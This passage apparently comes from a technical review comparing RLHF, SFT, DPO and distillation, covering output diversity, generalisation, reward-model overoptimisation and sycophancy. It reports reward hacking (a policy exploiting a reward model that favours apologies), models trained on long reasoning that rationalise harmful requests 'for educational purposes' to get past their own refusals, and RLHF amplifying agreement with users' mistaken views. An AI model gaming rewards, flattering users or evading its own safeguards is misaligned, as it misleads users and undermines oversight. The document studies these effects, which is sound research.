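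Think's stories used far more varied word sequences than the pretrained model's, with a score of 0.80 against 0.23, but their variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A reader judging by wording alone would have wrongly thought the model had become more inventive.

This study is the closest to a repeat of Kirk and colleagues' experiment on a newer model. It confirms that post-training reduces variety but doesn't measure the generalisation gap. Karouzos and colleagues cite another 2026 study, led by Karouzos, which found that when models move to a new domain, the method of adapting them matters more than the alignment objective. Kirk and colleagues' finding that RLHF generalises better on hard shifts still rests on models from 2023 and earlier.

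### Variety among good answers

A model that writes nonsense half the time scores well on most measures of variety, so Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025) counted only usable outputs in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*. They gave models 108 open-ended programming tasks, each specifying only the form of the input. A program counted if it ran without errors, and two programs counted as different if they gave different results on the same test inputs. For stories, an AI judge rated quality and similarity.

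On this measure, preference-trained models produced more variety than SFT or pretrained models. Suppose an SFT model writes 16 programs, of which five run, and all five do different things. If a preference-trained model also writes 16, of which 14 run and do nine different things between them, it offers nine useful options rather than five.

Yet a smaller share of the second model's working programs are distinct, nine of 14 compared with all five of the first model's. Shypula and colleagues also found that preference-trained models' good programs varied less in what they did, but the models wrote so many more good programs that they still produced more distinct ones overall. RLHF therefore does narrow the range of good answers, though most users won't notice until they ask for a great many.

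In some of the comparisons, the models differ in more than their training method. The Llama 2 SFT models came from an open research project and the RL models came from Meta, and they were trained on different data. Most of the Llama 3.1 stages came from one project, so those results are better evidence about the effect of the training method.

Karouzos and colleagues made a similar split on tasks with checkable answers and found that the proportions depend heavily on the task. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the lost variety came from correct answers becoming more alike. On a set of short programming problems, only 38% did, and the rest came from fewer mistakes.

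### Variety of viewpoint

When a question has no best answer, a model with a narrower range of answers favours one side. Dierking and colleagues studied this using everyday decisions that people from different cultures might make differently, such as whether to put the family or the individual first. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 towards one side of six such divides, then repeated the training towards the opposite side.

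With SFT, the models needed only a small fraction of the first pass through the data to start choosing the trained side on nearly all new questions. As training continued, they became worse at taking the other side when told to. In most of these failures, the model could no longer tell which answer matched the other view; it rarely refused outright to follow the instruction. Extra fine-tuning on recognising the two views restored much of the lost ability and mostly did not change the model's default opinion.

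The shift carried over to work and family life, topics that training had left out, and to answers in the model's own words, although training had used only multiple-choice questions. RLHF and DPO had similar effects on the models Dierking and colleagues tried them on. All three methods, including SFT, generalised the bias well here. In most runs, every training comparison deliberately favoured the same view, so the results show what the methods can do to a model, but not how one-sided any released chatbot is.

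### Rewarding variety directly

If the objective causes the loss, changing the objective should reduce it. *Diverse Preference Learning* gives the two halves of the KL penalty separate weights, α for entropy and β for closeness to the SFT model. The best policy is then proportional to

π₀(y | x)^(β/α) × exp(r(x, y)/α).

Setting α equal to β gives ordinary RLHF. With α = 1 and β = 0.05, the policy writes the full hospital summary 66% of the time, the date summary 25% and the café summary 9%, whereas ordinary RLHF at β = 0.05 would almost always write the full one. Setting α = 1 roughly reproduces the split in people's preferences. The method worked best with α between β and 1, which suggests that some of the disagreement was noise.

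GX-Chen and colleagues keep the penalty and change the reward. Their method, MARA, raises the reward of rarer good answers until the formula makes them as likely as a good answer that the reference model already produces often. If one good summary is 100 times as common as another and β is 0.05, the rarer one's reward must rise by 0.23. They report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

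Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, multiply each answer's quality reward by a score for how much it differs from the other answers to the same prompt. In their method, Darling, the policy writes eight answers to a prompt, and a classifier decides which ones say the same thing. If two of four jokes use the same pun, each of those two differs from two of the other three, so it keeps two thirds of its reward. The other two jokes differ from all the rest and keep their full reward. The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, with GPT-4o as the judge of quality.

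| Training | Win rate, corrected for length (%) | Distinct answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.9 | 5.28 |
| GRPO, quality only | 48.7 | 2.08 |
| DivPO | 43.5 | 4.34 |
| Darling | 55.2 | 5.49 |

DivPO is a form of DPO that trains a model to favour the most unusual of the good answers over the least unusual of the poor ones. It recovered much of the variety but lost some quality. Darling beat quality-only training on both variety and quality, probably because a policy that keeps trying different answers finds more good ones to reinforce. It also did best on a creative-writing benchmark without being trained specifically on such prompts. A 70-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern.

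The variety score deserves some caution because the classifier in Darling's reward learned from the same human labels as the one the benchmark uses to count distinct answers. The policy was therefore trained on a measure very close to the one used to test it. In one published example, the user asked for a single shop to try for a leather wallet, without the reasoning. The original 70-billion-parameter model answered "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, it named three different brands in four answers, but each answer included several sentences of the explanation that the user had declined.

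*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes MoDA, a method that rewards a model for giving varied answers. During training, the prompt includes one of six numbered roles for the model to play, and each role earns more when its answer is far from the nearest answer given by the other five. A reward for variety is as open to reward hacking as any other, so MoDA gives it only to answers above a quality threshold, set separately for each prompt from the original model's answers. It also penalises answers that are too long or in the wrong language, since both are easy ways to look different.

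An 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way named 40 different shades of blue when asked for one 100 times, compared with 18 before training. Its average score on seven general benchmarks rose by 10 points. Users who want one dependable answer can leave out the role number, and the model then responds in its standard way.

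## Language-model experiments with checkable answers

RLHF may outperform supervised fine-tuning (SFT) because the model trains on its own answers, because it uses a learned reward, or both. Studies of maths, puzzles and navigation use verifiable rewards instead of a learned one, so they isolate the effect of this training compared with imitating demonstrations. They can't show whether a learned reward generalises, and their results apply to RLHF only where its reward model judges the model's answers correctly.

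### A change of rule

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model, which accepts text and images, on two tasks. In the card game GeneralPoints, the model has to combine the numbers on four cards, using each once, into a formula that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt gave the new values. In the navigation task, V-IRL, the model follows directions through city streets. It learned to give its turns as compass points, such as "northeast", and in the test had to give them as "left" or "slightly right".

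Every run began with SFT. One copy of the resulting model then continued with SFT on expert answers, while another switched to RL with PPO, using the same amount of computing. A model that answered wrongly got a message from the checking program and could try again, up to a limit. The table gives percentage scores on the changed versions of each task.

| Change from training | Starting model | After more SFT | After RL |
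|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, cards as text | 11.5 | 3.4 | 15.0 |
| Card values, cards as images | 11.2 | 5.6 | 14.2 |
| Turn words, streets as text | 80.8 | 1.3 | 91.8 |
| Turn words, streets as images | 35.7 | 2.5 | 45.0 |
| Card colour, cards as images | 23.6 | 13.7 | 41.2 |
| New cities, streets as images | 16.7 | 11.1 | 77.8 |

The scores for new turn words are for single steps, not whole routes. If errors were independent, a model that got 80.8% of steps right would complete about 12% of ten-step routes, and one that got 91.8% right would complete about 43%. With images, neither method completed more than 1% of routes that used the new turn words. The new-cities test had only 18 routes, so its percentages correspond to 3, 2 and 14 completed routes.

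When the rules changed, much of the difference between the methods came from SFT losing a skill that the starting model already had. In text navigation, SFT's decline accounts for 79.5 points of the 90.5-point final gap, and RL's improvement accounts for the other 11. In the text card game, SFT's decline accounts for 8.1 of the 11.6 points. These results are stronger evidence that SFT can destroy a skill than that RL can create one. By contrast, in the tests with new colours and new cities, RL made large gains and SFT had smaller losses.

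The SFT dataset for the card game held 800,000 demonstrations, so a shortage of data doesn't explain why SFT failed. But all the demonstrations used the same card values, much as driving down a long straight road gave Pomerleau thousands of nearly identical images.

RL's gain in the card game was small and depended on allowing repeated attempts. On the new card values, RL added 0.5 points with one attempt per problem and 6.0 with ten attempts and the same total computing. The test changed the card values and, at the same time, introduced numbers above 10, which had never occurred in training. An example of the changed prompt in the paper's appendix gives the new values but still describes the output format with face cards counting as 10. If the real test prompts contained the same error, the models received contradictory instructions.

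RL still needed SFT first. Without it, the model wrote long, rambling answers from which the checking program couldn't extract a formula, and every RL run failed. Too much SFT was also a problem. When RL started from a heavily overfitted model that got under 1% of steps right with the new turn words, the model never recovered the lost skill. RL trained it only with the old words, so the reward didn't favour relearning the new ones.

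### Instructions that never vary

If every training example contains the same instruction, a model can ignore it without being penalised in training. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether SFT models do this, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In one test, the prompt included an instruction to answer "1" for up, "2" for down and so on, but the checking program accepted only the original words. A model that followed the prompt would have scored zero. Qwen2.5-7B, after SFT on plain answers, scored 93%. The same model scored zero when the program accepted the numbers instead.

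Lin and colleagues then changed the demonstrations. In Sokoban, they replaced the four move names in each example with random words and explained those words in the prompt. In the card game, they varied the values of the face cards. Separately, they added worked reasoning before each answer. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B as percentages.

| Training | Sokoban, familiar | Sokoban, numbered moves | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, familiar | Cards, all faces 5 | Cards, faces 11, 12, 13 |
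|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 9 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT, reasoning | 100 | 80 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 10 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varied prompts nearly solved the problem of renamed moves. But on the rule change that Chu and colleagues used, with face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts raised the score only from 6% to 7%, while worked reasoning alone raised it to 86%. The model probably struggled with that test mainly because it had to produce a formula immediately from unfamiliar numbers, not because it ignored the new rule. The lack of variety in the prompts therefore explains only part of the original result.

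SFT with both changes beat RL in every column of the table. The main exception outside the table was a harder card game with five cards, in which a Llama model solved 37% of problems after RL and 23% after the improved SFT. The RL runs were not always a strong comparison. In Sokoban, the Llama model trained by RL solved only 43% of the familiar puzzles, so its poor results on new ones may be weak evidence about transfer. Lin and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint by its average score on these same tests, which a developer can't do without knowing what changes users will make.

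Lin and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by RL on each task, sampled 16 answers to each prompt from the trained model, and kept the correct ones as the reasoning examples. The most successful form of imitation therefore relied on a model that had already learned the task through RL.

### Stopping too early

In 2025 Huan and colleagues reported a similar contrast outside games. Models trained by RL on maths also improved in other subjects, while SFT on maths often made models worse at tasks that don't involve reasoning. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the SFT half of that experiment but trained for longer.

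One study fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 maths problems with long worked solutions from a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only solutions with correct answers. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths, but it had gained little in coding and science and had become worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, its scores on several of these tests fell, recovered and then rose above their starting levels. Researchers who stopped training during the dip would have concluded that SFT doesn't generalise.

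Answer length followed a similar course. Early in training, the model wrote very long answers and kept returning to unproductive approaches. Later, its answers became shorter and more accurate. It seems to have learned to write text that looked like long reasoning before it learned to reason usefully.

The outcome also depended on what the model copied. The table gives final scores in per cent for the 14-billion-parameter model.

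| Training data | Competition maths | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| Maths with long reasoning | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| The same solutions without the long reasoning | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| A number game with long reasoning | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

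The human-written solutions were short and sometimes skipped steps, and training on them lowered every score in the table. In the number game, Countdown, the player adds, subtracts, multiplies and divides given numbers to reach a target. Training on Countdown examples improved scores in science and programming, although the examples contain neither. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model learned from them a general procedure of trying something, checking it, and going back if it fails.

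This worked only for models that were already capable. With the same maths data, a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained little or got worse on every test and kept writing overlong answers. Size alone wasn't enough. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2.5 started out weaker at reasoning than the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3, and it gained little in maths from the number game.

A comparison by Ren and colleagues bears on the claim that copying overfits when demonstrations are few. They fixed the number of training steps and the batch size. Eight passes through 2,500 examples gave 59.9% in science and 61.7% in competition maths, while one pass through 20,000 gave 46.8% and 48.0%. The smaller set did better because the model saw each example more often. Clear overfitting appeared only when they doubled the learning rate and the number of passes, and never lowered the rate during training.

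Ren and colleagues also found that training on long reasoning made all three models they tested comply with harmful requests more often. The increase was much smaller when the training solutions left out the long reasoning. The trained models often began with a warning, then justified the request as "for educational purposes" and answered it. This self-justification appeared in 67% of responses after training with long reasoning, 31% after training without it, and 6% before training. Ren and colleagues suspect that the models had learned to work around obstacles in general, including their own refusals. If so, the harm came from the same kind of generalisation as the gains in coding and science.

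They also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same starting model, problems and number of updates. SFT did better on all five reasoning tests, and results on other tests were mixed. But SFT could copy a larger model's solutions, while GRPO had only the policy's own attempts, and the two methods used different amounts of compute in total. The result is useful to developers with access to a strong teacher model, but it doesn't show which method learns more from the same information.

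### As many examples as RL had attempts

Comparisons between SFT and RL often give both methods the same prompts but different amounts of data, because RL may use eight attempts at each prompt while SFT uses one answer. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) corrected for this in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 17,391 maths problems and measured its average score on 12 tests outside maths, including science, planning and common sense. They then used SFT to train the same starting model on datasets of different sizes, some from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, and others from the model they had just trained with RL.

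| Training | Examples | Average outside maths |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 33.8 |
| RL | 8 rollouts per prompt | 43.8 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | 15,607 | 34.9 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | 14,512 | 38.7 |
| SFT on a mix, 70% from the RL model | about 15,000 | 40.1 |
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers | about 138,000 | 36.7 |
| SFT on the RL model's answers | about 138,000 | 43.7 |
| SFT on a mix, 90% from the RL model | about 138,000 | 44.4 |

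Hou and colleagues found that SFT fell well short of RL when it had one correct answer per prompt. SFT came close when they gave it as many correct answers as RL had found, about 39,600, and caught up when they matched RL's total number of rollouts.

The best mixture scored 0.6 points above RL, but this is only about one standard error of the difference, and each figure comes from a single training run. On a second starting model, Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL 42.5. There is good evidence that SFT can match RL in this setting, but only weak evidence that it can beat it.

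In the large datasets, 71% of the examples had wrong final answers, and SFT trained the model to reproduce these examples in full. Hou and colleagues think they still helped because most of their steps were sound. One AI judge rated the reasoning as correct or mostly correct in 82% of a sample, and another did so in 91%. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones gave an average of 43.4, no better than before.

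The successful datasets came mostly or entirely from the model that RL had trained. With the same number of examples from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT stayed 7 points behind RL. This form of SFT therefore still requires running RL first to produce the examples. The experiment suggests that much of RL's advantage lies in those examples. Ordinary SFT on them can pass most of the benefit to another copy of the starting model.

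One benefit of more examples may be a wider range of methods. Hou and colleagues had an AI model label the mathematical methods in each solution, such as symmetry or proof by contradiction. One answer per prompt from the RL model covered 101 methods, and eight answers per prompt covered 132. When they removed solutions that used rare methods, the number of times the trained model successfully used those methods on MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, fell from 108 to 40.

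They also proved that, in a very small simplified transformer, RL learns all the correct methods equally while SFT neglects those that are rare in its data. But the methods start out equally likely in that model. In a real policy, some start out rare, and GX-Chen and colleagues showed that equal rewards tend to keep them rare.

In this study, repeating examples worked less well than adding new ones. Three passes through the 39,600 correct answers gave a lower average score than one pass through the full set, with a similar amount of computing. Ren and colleagues had found repetition more useful than new examples. The results may differ because Ren and colleagues' long solutions, written by a larger model, were hard to learn in one pass, whereas most of Hou and colleagues' best examples resembled what the starting model already wrote.

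Some of the differences between the averages may reflect answer format, so part of the apparent improvement in general reasoning may be a model learning to finish with a readable answer. MMLU-Pro offers up to ten choices per question, so guessing should score around 10%. The untrained model scored 9.2%, the model trained by SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per prompt scored 1.1%, and the RL model scored 45.7%. A score of 1.1% suggests that the scoring program often failed to find an answer in the expected form. MMLU-Pro, a planning test and a set of difficult puzzles together account for about four fifths of RL's ten-point average gain. On the other nine tests, RL's average gain was 2.7 points.

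### Examples that are too hard

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sampled answer to it gets the same reward, so it skips problems that the policy always or never solves. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* that this accidental filter explains much of RL's advantage, because SFT trains on every example, however hard.

Lu and colleagues tested how the difficulty of training examples affects models that name the object in a photograph or locate an object from a description. They ran each model eight times on every training example and counted an example as easy if all eight answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. They then trained separately on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard examples. For a 7-billion-parameter model, supervised fine-tuning on hard examples raised accuracy on familiar photographs by 7.1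 points but lowered it on drawings and other artistic images by 14.1. Medium examples raised both, by 7.3 and 1.4 points.

In the main comparison, an SFT model trained without the hard examples averaged 61.1% on four unfamiliar test sets, compared with 59.5% for GRPO and 57.6% for SFT on all the data. (The paper prints the first average as 62.1%, but the four scores it lists average 61.1%.) Hard examples made up 13.5% of the data in one of these tasks, and even a 5% share caused a noticeable drop. They produced much larger gradients than the other examples, so a few of them could dominate training.

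This is better evidence for copying alone than the results of Lin and Hou, because the main tests used the datasets' existing labels, not answers from a model trained by RL. The method needed rollouts only to sort the examples, and it took between a third and a fifth as long as GRPO, including the sorting. However, each answer was a single label or a box around an object, so there was little chance for one mistake to lead to another, as can happen in a long solution.

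Hou and colleagues saw something similar in maths. When they dropped the problems the model had never solved during RL, SFT did better outside maths, even though the dataset shrank from about 15,000 examples to 10,000. Both results fit Gekhman and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't know can damage its existing knowledge.

### Staying close to the starting model

Another explanation for RL's advantage is that on-policy training changes a model less. According to Lin and colleagues' summary, *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that SFT makes a model forget more than RL does when it adapts to a new task. The forgetting came with a larger shift in the model's output probabilities. RL trains the model on its own attempts, so the model tends to stay closer to where it started.

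The three hospital summaries show why. Their starting probabilities are 0.5 (café), 0.3 (date) and 0.2 (full). Suppose a program rejects the café summary and accepts the other two. If RL only removes the café summary and keeps the other two in proportion, their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and the KL divergence from the starting policy is log(1/0.5), or 0.69. This is the smallest KL divergence possible for a policy that always passes the check.

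SFT on demonstrations of only the full summary would also produce a policy that always passes, but with a divergence of 1.61. If the trainer instead wrote a correct summary that the starting policy would produce once in 10,000 attempts, a policy that copied it perfectly would have a divergence of 9.21. All three policies earn the same reward, but they differ in how much else about the model may have changed.

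A model can retain its old skills during training without learning anything that transfers to other tasks. A chatbot that learns to fill in tax forms and can still translate French has retained an old skill. Transfer would mean, for example, that training a model on maths also made it better at chemistry. Staying close to the starting model helps with retention, but it can't by itself supply an ability that the model lacked.

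Ren and colleagues point out that many comparisons of SFT and RL start with instruction-tuned models and measure retention. SFT's collapse in Chu and colleagues' text navigation test is also mainly a loss of an existing skill. Ren's and Hou's experiments are better evidence about gaining skills, because they tested pretrained models for improvement in subjects the training data didn't cover.

Staying close to the starting model also seems to help transfer, but it matters less than the data. Lin and colleagues added penalties to SFT that kept either the model's parameters or its output probabilities near their starting values. When the demonstrations contained only answers, this helped the model follow changed instructions, though less than varied prompts did. It could also slightly lower scores on familiar and harder problems. In Hou and colleagues' experiments, answers from the RL model,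 which was trained from the same starting model, were better training data than answers from the stronger Qwen3-14B. However, Ren and colleagues got broad gains by training on a larger model's long solutions, and similar results when DeepSeek-R1 wrote the solutions. Training data need not resemble what the starting model would write if the model is capable enough and trains for long enough.

### A teacher that scores the student's own attempts

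Developers can also use on-policy data without a checkable reward. In distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model, usually through SFT on the teacher's answers. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* describes a drawback of this method, which is that the student learns in contexts the teacher often reaches rather than those the student reaches itself. Other cloned policies have the same problem, called covariate shift.

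In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every word of it. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* (2026) gives the score for each word as

log(teacher's probability for the word) − log(student's probability for the word).

Suppose the student has written "Your appointment is now on". It gives "3", the old date, a probability of 0.25, while the teacher gives it 0.01. If the student writes "3", that word scores −3.22. The student gives "10" a probability of 0.30 and the teacher gives it 0.90, so if the student writes "10", that word scores 1.10. Training makes words with positive scores more likely and words with negative scores less likely. Unlike GRPO, the method can therefore single out the wrong date.

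On-policy distillation resembles DAgger, except that the teacher scores the word the student chose instead of supplying a better one. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) credits the method with reducing the compounding errors of ordinary imitation, but notes that this scoring encourages the student to concentrate on the teacher's most likely answers, which could reduce output diversity. *When Teacher Guidance Misleads* lists Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 among the recent models whose developers have adopted the method.

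*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two conditions for success beyond training the student on its own text. The student and teacher must have compatible patterns of thinking, and the teacher must have abilities that are new to the student. A teacher with a higher test score doesn't necessarily meet the second condition. These findings agree with Swamy and colleagues' result that a policy gains nothing from its own outputs without a way to tell the good ones from the bad.

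The teacher can also be a copy of the student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes this method, called self-distillation, in which the copy receives extra information, such as a worked solution or feedback on the attempt, and uses it to score what the student wrote. A copy that has seen a trainer's summary of the hospital letter can recognise "3 March" as a mistake even if the student can't. The student then learns to avoid the mistake without seeing the summary. Developers still need someone to write demonstrations, but they use them to judge the student's attempts rather than as text for the student to copy.

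## Experiments and incidents in which the learned reward misleads

A reward model learns from comparisons of particular answers, and RL then moves the policy away from those answers. The reward model therefore has to generalise too, and it may score unusual answers less accurately, whereas a program that checks maths answers works equally well however unusual they are. If the reward model overrates a new answer, RL reinforces that answer just as it would a good one.

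*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This does little harm while apologies are rare, but a policy that learns to exploit the error can apologise in every answer. Its score then keeps rising while the quality of its answers declines. This is called overoptimisation, and it also occurred in Ibarz and colleagues' test of frozen reward models.

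### A reward model in place of people

Tracing this decline with human judges would take a great many comparisons at every stage of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model in place of the judges. This "gold" model, which had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N sampling or PPO without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the gold model.

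The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the SFT policy it started from. If the SFT policy's gold score counts as zero, the curves are

best-of-N: gold score = d(α − βd)

RL: gold score = d(α − β log d).

The parameter α reflects how quickly optimisation improves results at first, and β how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. This β is not the strength of the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data for N up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for N up to 60,000.

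The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/2β, where the gold score is α²/4β. The KL divergence of best-of-N is log N − (N − 1)/N, so each value of d corresponds to a particular number of samples N. The table shows the curve for two hypothetical proxies, both with α = 1.

| Samples (N) | d | Gold score, β = 0.25 | Gold score, β = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
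| 1,400 | 2.50 | 0.94 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 | 1.16 |

With the weaker proxy, a developer should stop at about 147 samples. Reducing β by a fifth raises the peak by a quarter and moves it to about 1,400 samples. The RL curve peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1), so the position of its peak is even more sensitive to β.

In the real experiments, β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models tolerated more optimisation. More comparisons also helped, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference to the gold score, whereas using four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

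Random errors in the proxy can't easily explain the fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with equal variance. Choosing an answer whose proxy score is 2 points above average then still raises the expected gold score by 1 point. For the gold score to fall, the relation between the two scores has to change as the policy moves away from familiar text. Gao and colleagues give the example of a proxy that keeps rewarding longer answers after the extra length stops helping.

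The gold model is only a stand-in for human judgement, as one example shows. The policy was asked what is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one the proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. The proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 100 was about a tornado and had a gold score of −0.34. Out of 30,000, it was about a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge. The experiment measures how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not any mistakes in the labels themselves.

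### What later experiments changed

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but the same decline occurs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's win rates as the gold score for DPO and related methods. The curve that Gao and colleagues used for RL fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence. Correcting for answer length didn't remove the problem. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes.

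The missing piece was a formula for the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose that the largest achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. When K is small, the policy can't move far enough to use everything the reward model has learned. When K is large, the comparisons are the limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and choosing the best from a larger set brings slowly diminishing returns. If quality is normally distributed, the best of 10 answers is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, the best of 100 is 2.5 above and the best of 1,000 is 3.2 above. The formula implies that a developer should let K grow with the logarithm of M.

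To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label between 600 and 300,000 pairs. With noise-free labels, a curve in √log M explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in the peak gold score, while a straight line in M explained about half. The exact form is less certain, because log M without the square root fitted almost as well, and for the smallest proxy the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant.

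Each prompt came with 300 comparisons, so the larger datasets also had more prompts, from two in the smallest to 1,000 in the largest. The improvement may therefore come as much from the variety of prompts as from the number of comparisons. The tests used answers selected or reweighted from a fixed policy, so nobody has yet checked the formula on a policy trained by RL.

### Reward-model accuracy on new inputs

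Kirk and colleagues' reward model judged summaries almost as well when it was moved from Reddit posts to news articles. Leading reward models did less well on a broader benchmark, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which was built mostly from unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. They scored about 20 points lower on it than on the widely used original RewardBench.

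Some of that drop comes from the format. In the older test, a model chooses between two answers, while in the new one it picks the only correct answer out of four. A model that ranks the correct answer above each wrong one 93% of the time would put it first only 80% of the time if its errors were independent. Accuracy also varied greatly by subject. The model with the highest average, 84.1%, scored 98.4% at spotting off-topic answers but 66.3% at checking whether answers followed precise instructions, such as a ban on the letter "u".

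Whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the quality of the results depends on how the developer uses the model. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose the best of 16 answers, and the correlation between benchmark score and the quality of the chosen answers was 0.87. They then trained policies with PPO using 17 of the models. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring models hardly improved the policy because they had started from a different base model than the policy had. The policy also turned out worse when the reward model had learned from different prompts than those used in PPO.

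Other studies also found that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to RL results. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between the two. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two AI judges that had similar benchmark scores. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving while the other collapsed on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following. A more relevant benchmark may be a better guide. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can judge answers for individual users, reports that its scores correlate much more strongly with both best-of-N and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

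One reason for the mismatch is that accuracy depends only on ranking. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that even a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can make training very slow if it gives the policy's likely answers almost the same score. Their lower bound on the training time needed for a given improvement grows tenfold when the variance of those scores falls by a factor of 1,000. The best reward model also depends on the policy. One that separates terrible summaries from decent ones is useful for training a weak policy, but gives almost no signal to a policy that already writes decent summaries. Best-of-N avoids this problem because it uses only the ranking.

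Training with a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) compared language models that judged pairs of short stories. Some wrote out their reasoning first, and others gave only a verdict. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on stories written by people. But in seven of eight matched settings, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. One reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

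This doesn't prove that reasoning is bad for a judge. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, and the gold judge was itself verdict-only, so it may have shared the other verdict-only judges' preferences. A different, larger AI judge preferred the stories from verdict-only training in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which could easily be chance. In one of the winning runs, 94% of the stories began with the same line. Larger judges generally trained better policies, even when the judge was already larger than the policy, and this is the result that best matches earlier work.

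### How a preference for agreement grows

Sycophancy is the tendency to go along with a user's view even when it is wrong. It can start in the labels, unlike the errors in Gao and colleagues' experiment, because a rater may prefer an answer that feels supportive or may share the user's mistake. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when training on such labels makes the policy more sycophantic.

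Suppose a patient writes, "My appointment is still on 3 March, isn't it?" Let p be the probability that the SFT policy agrees. If training reaches the KL-penalised optimum, with β again the strength of the penalty, the probability of agreeing changes by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) over the policy's agreeing answers, m₀ is the same average over its correcting answers, and Z is the average over all of them. Agreement therefore becomes more common exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

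If the SFT policy agrees 30% of the time and 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, the reward difference is again 0.41. At β = 0.1, the best policy then agrees 96% of the time, far above both of those percentages. Because the best policy weights answers by the exponential of their reward divided by β, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can also outweigh many mediocre ones. Strong optimisation can therefore increase sycophancy even where corrections score higher on average.

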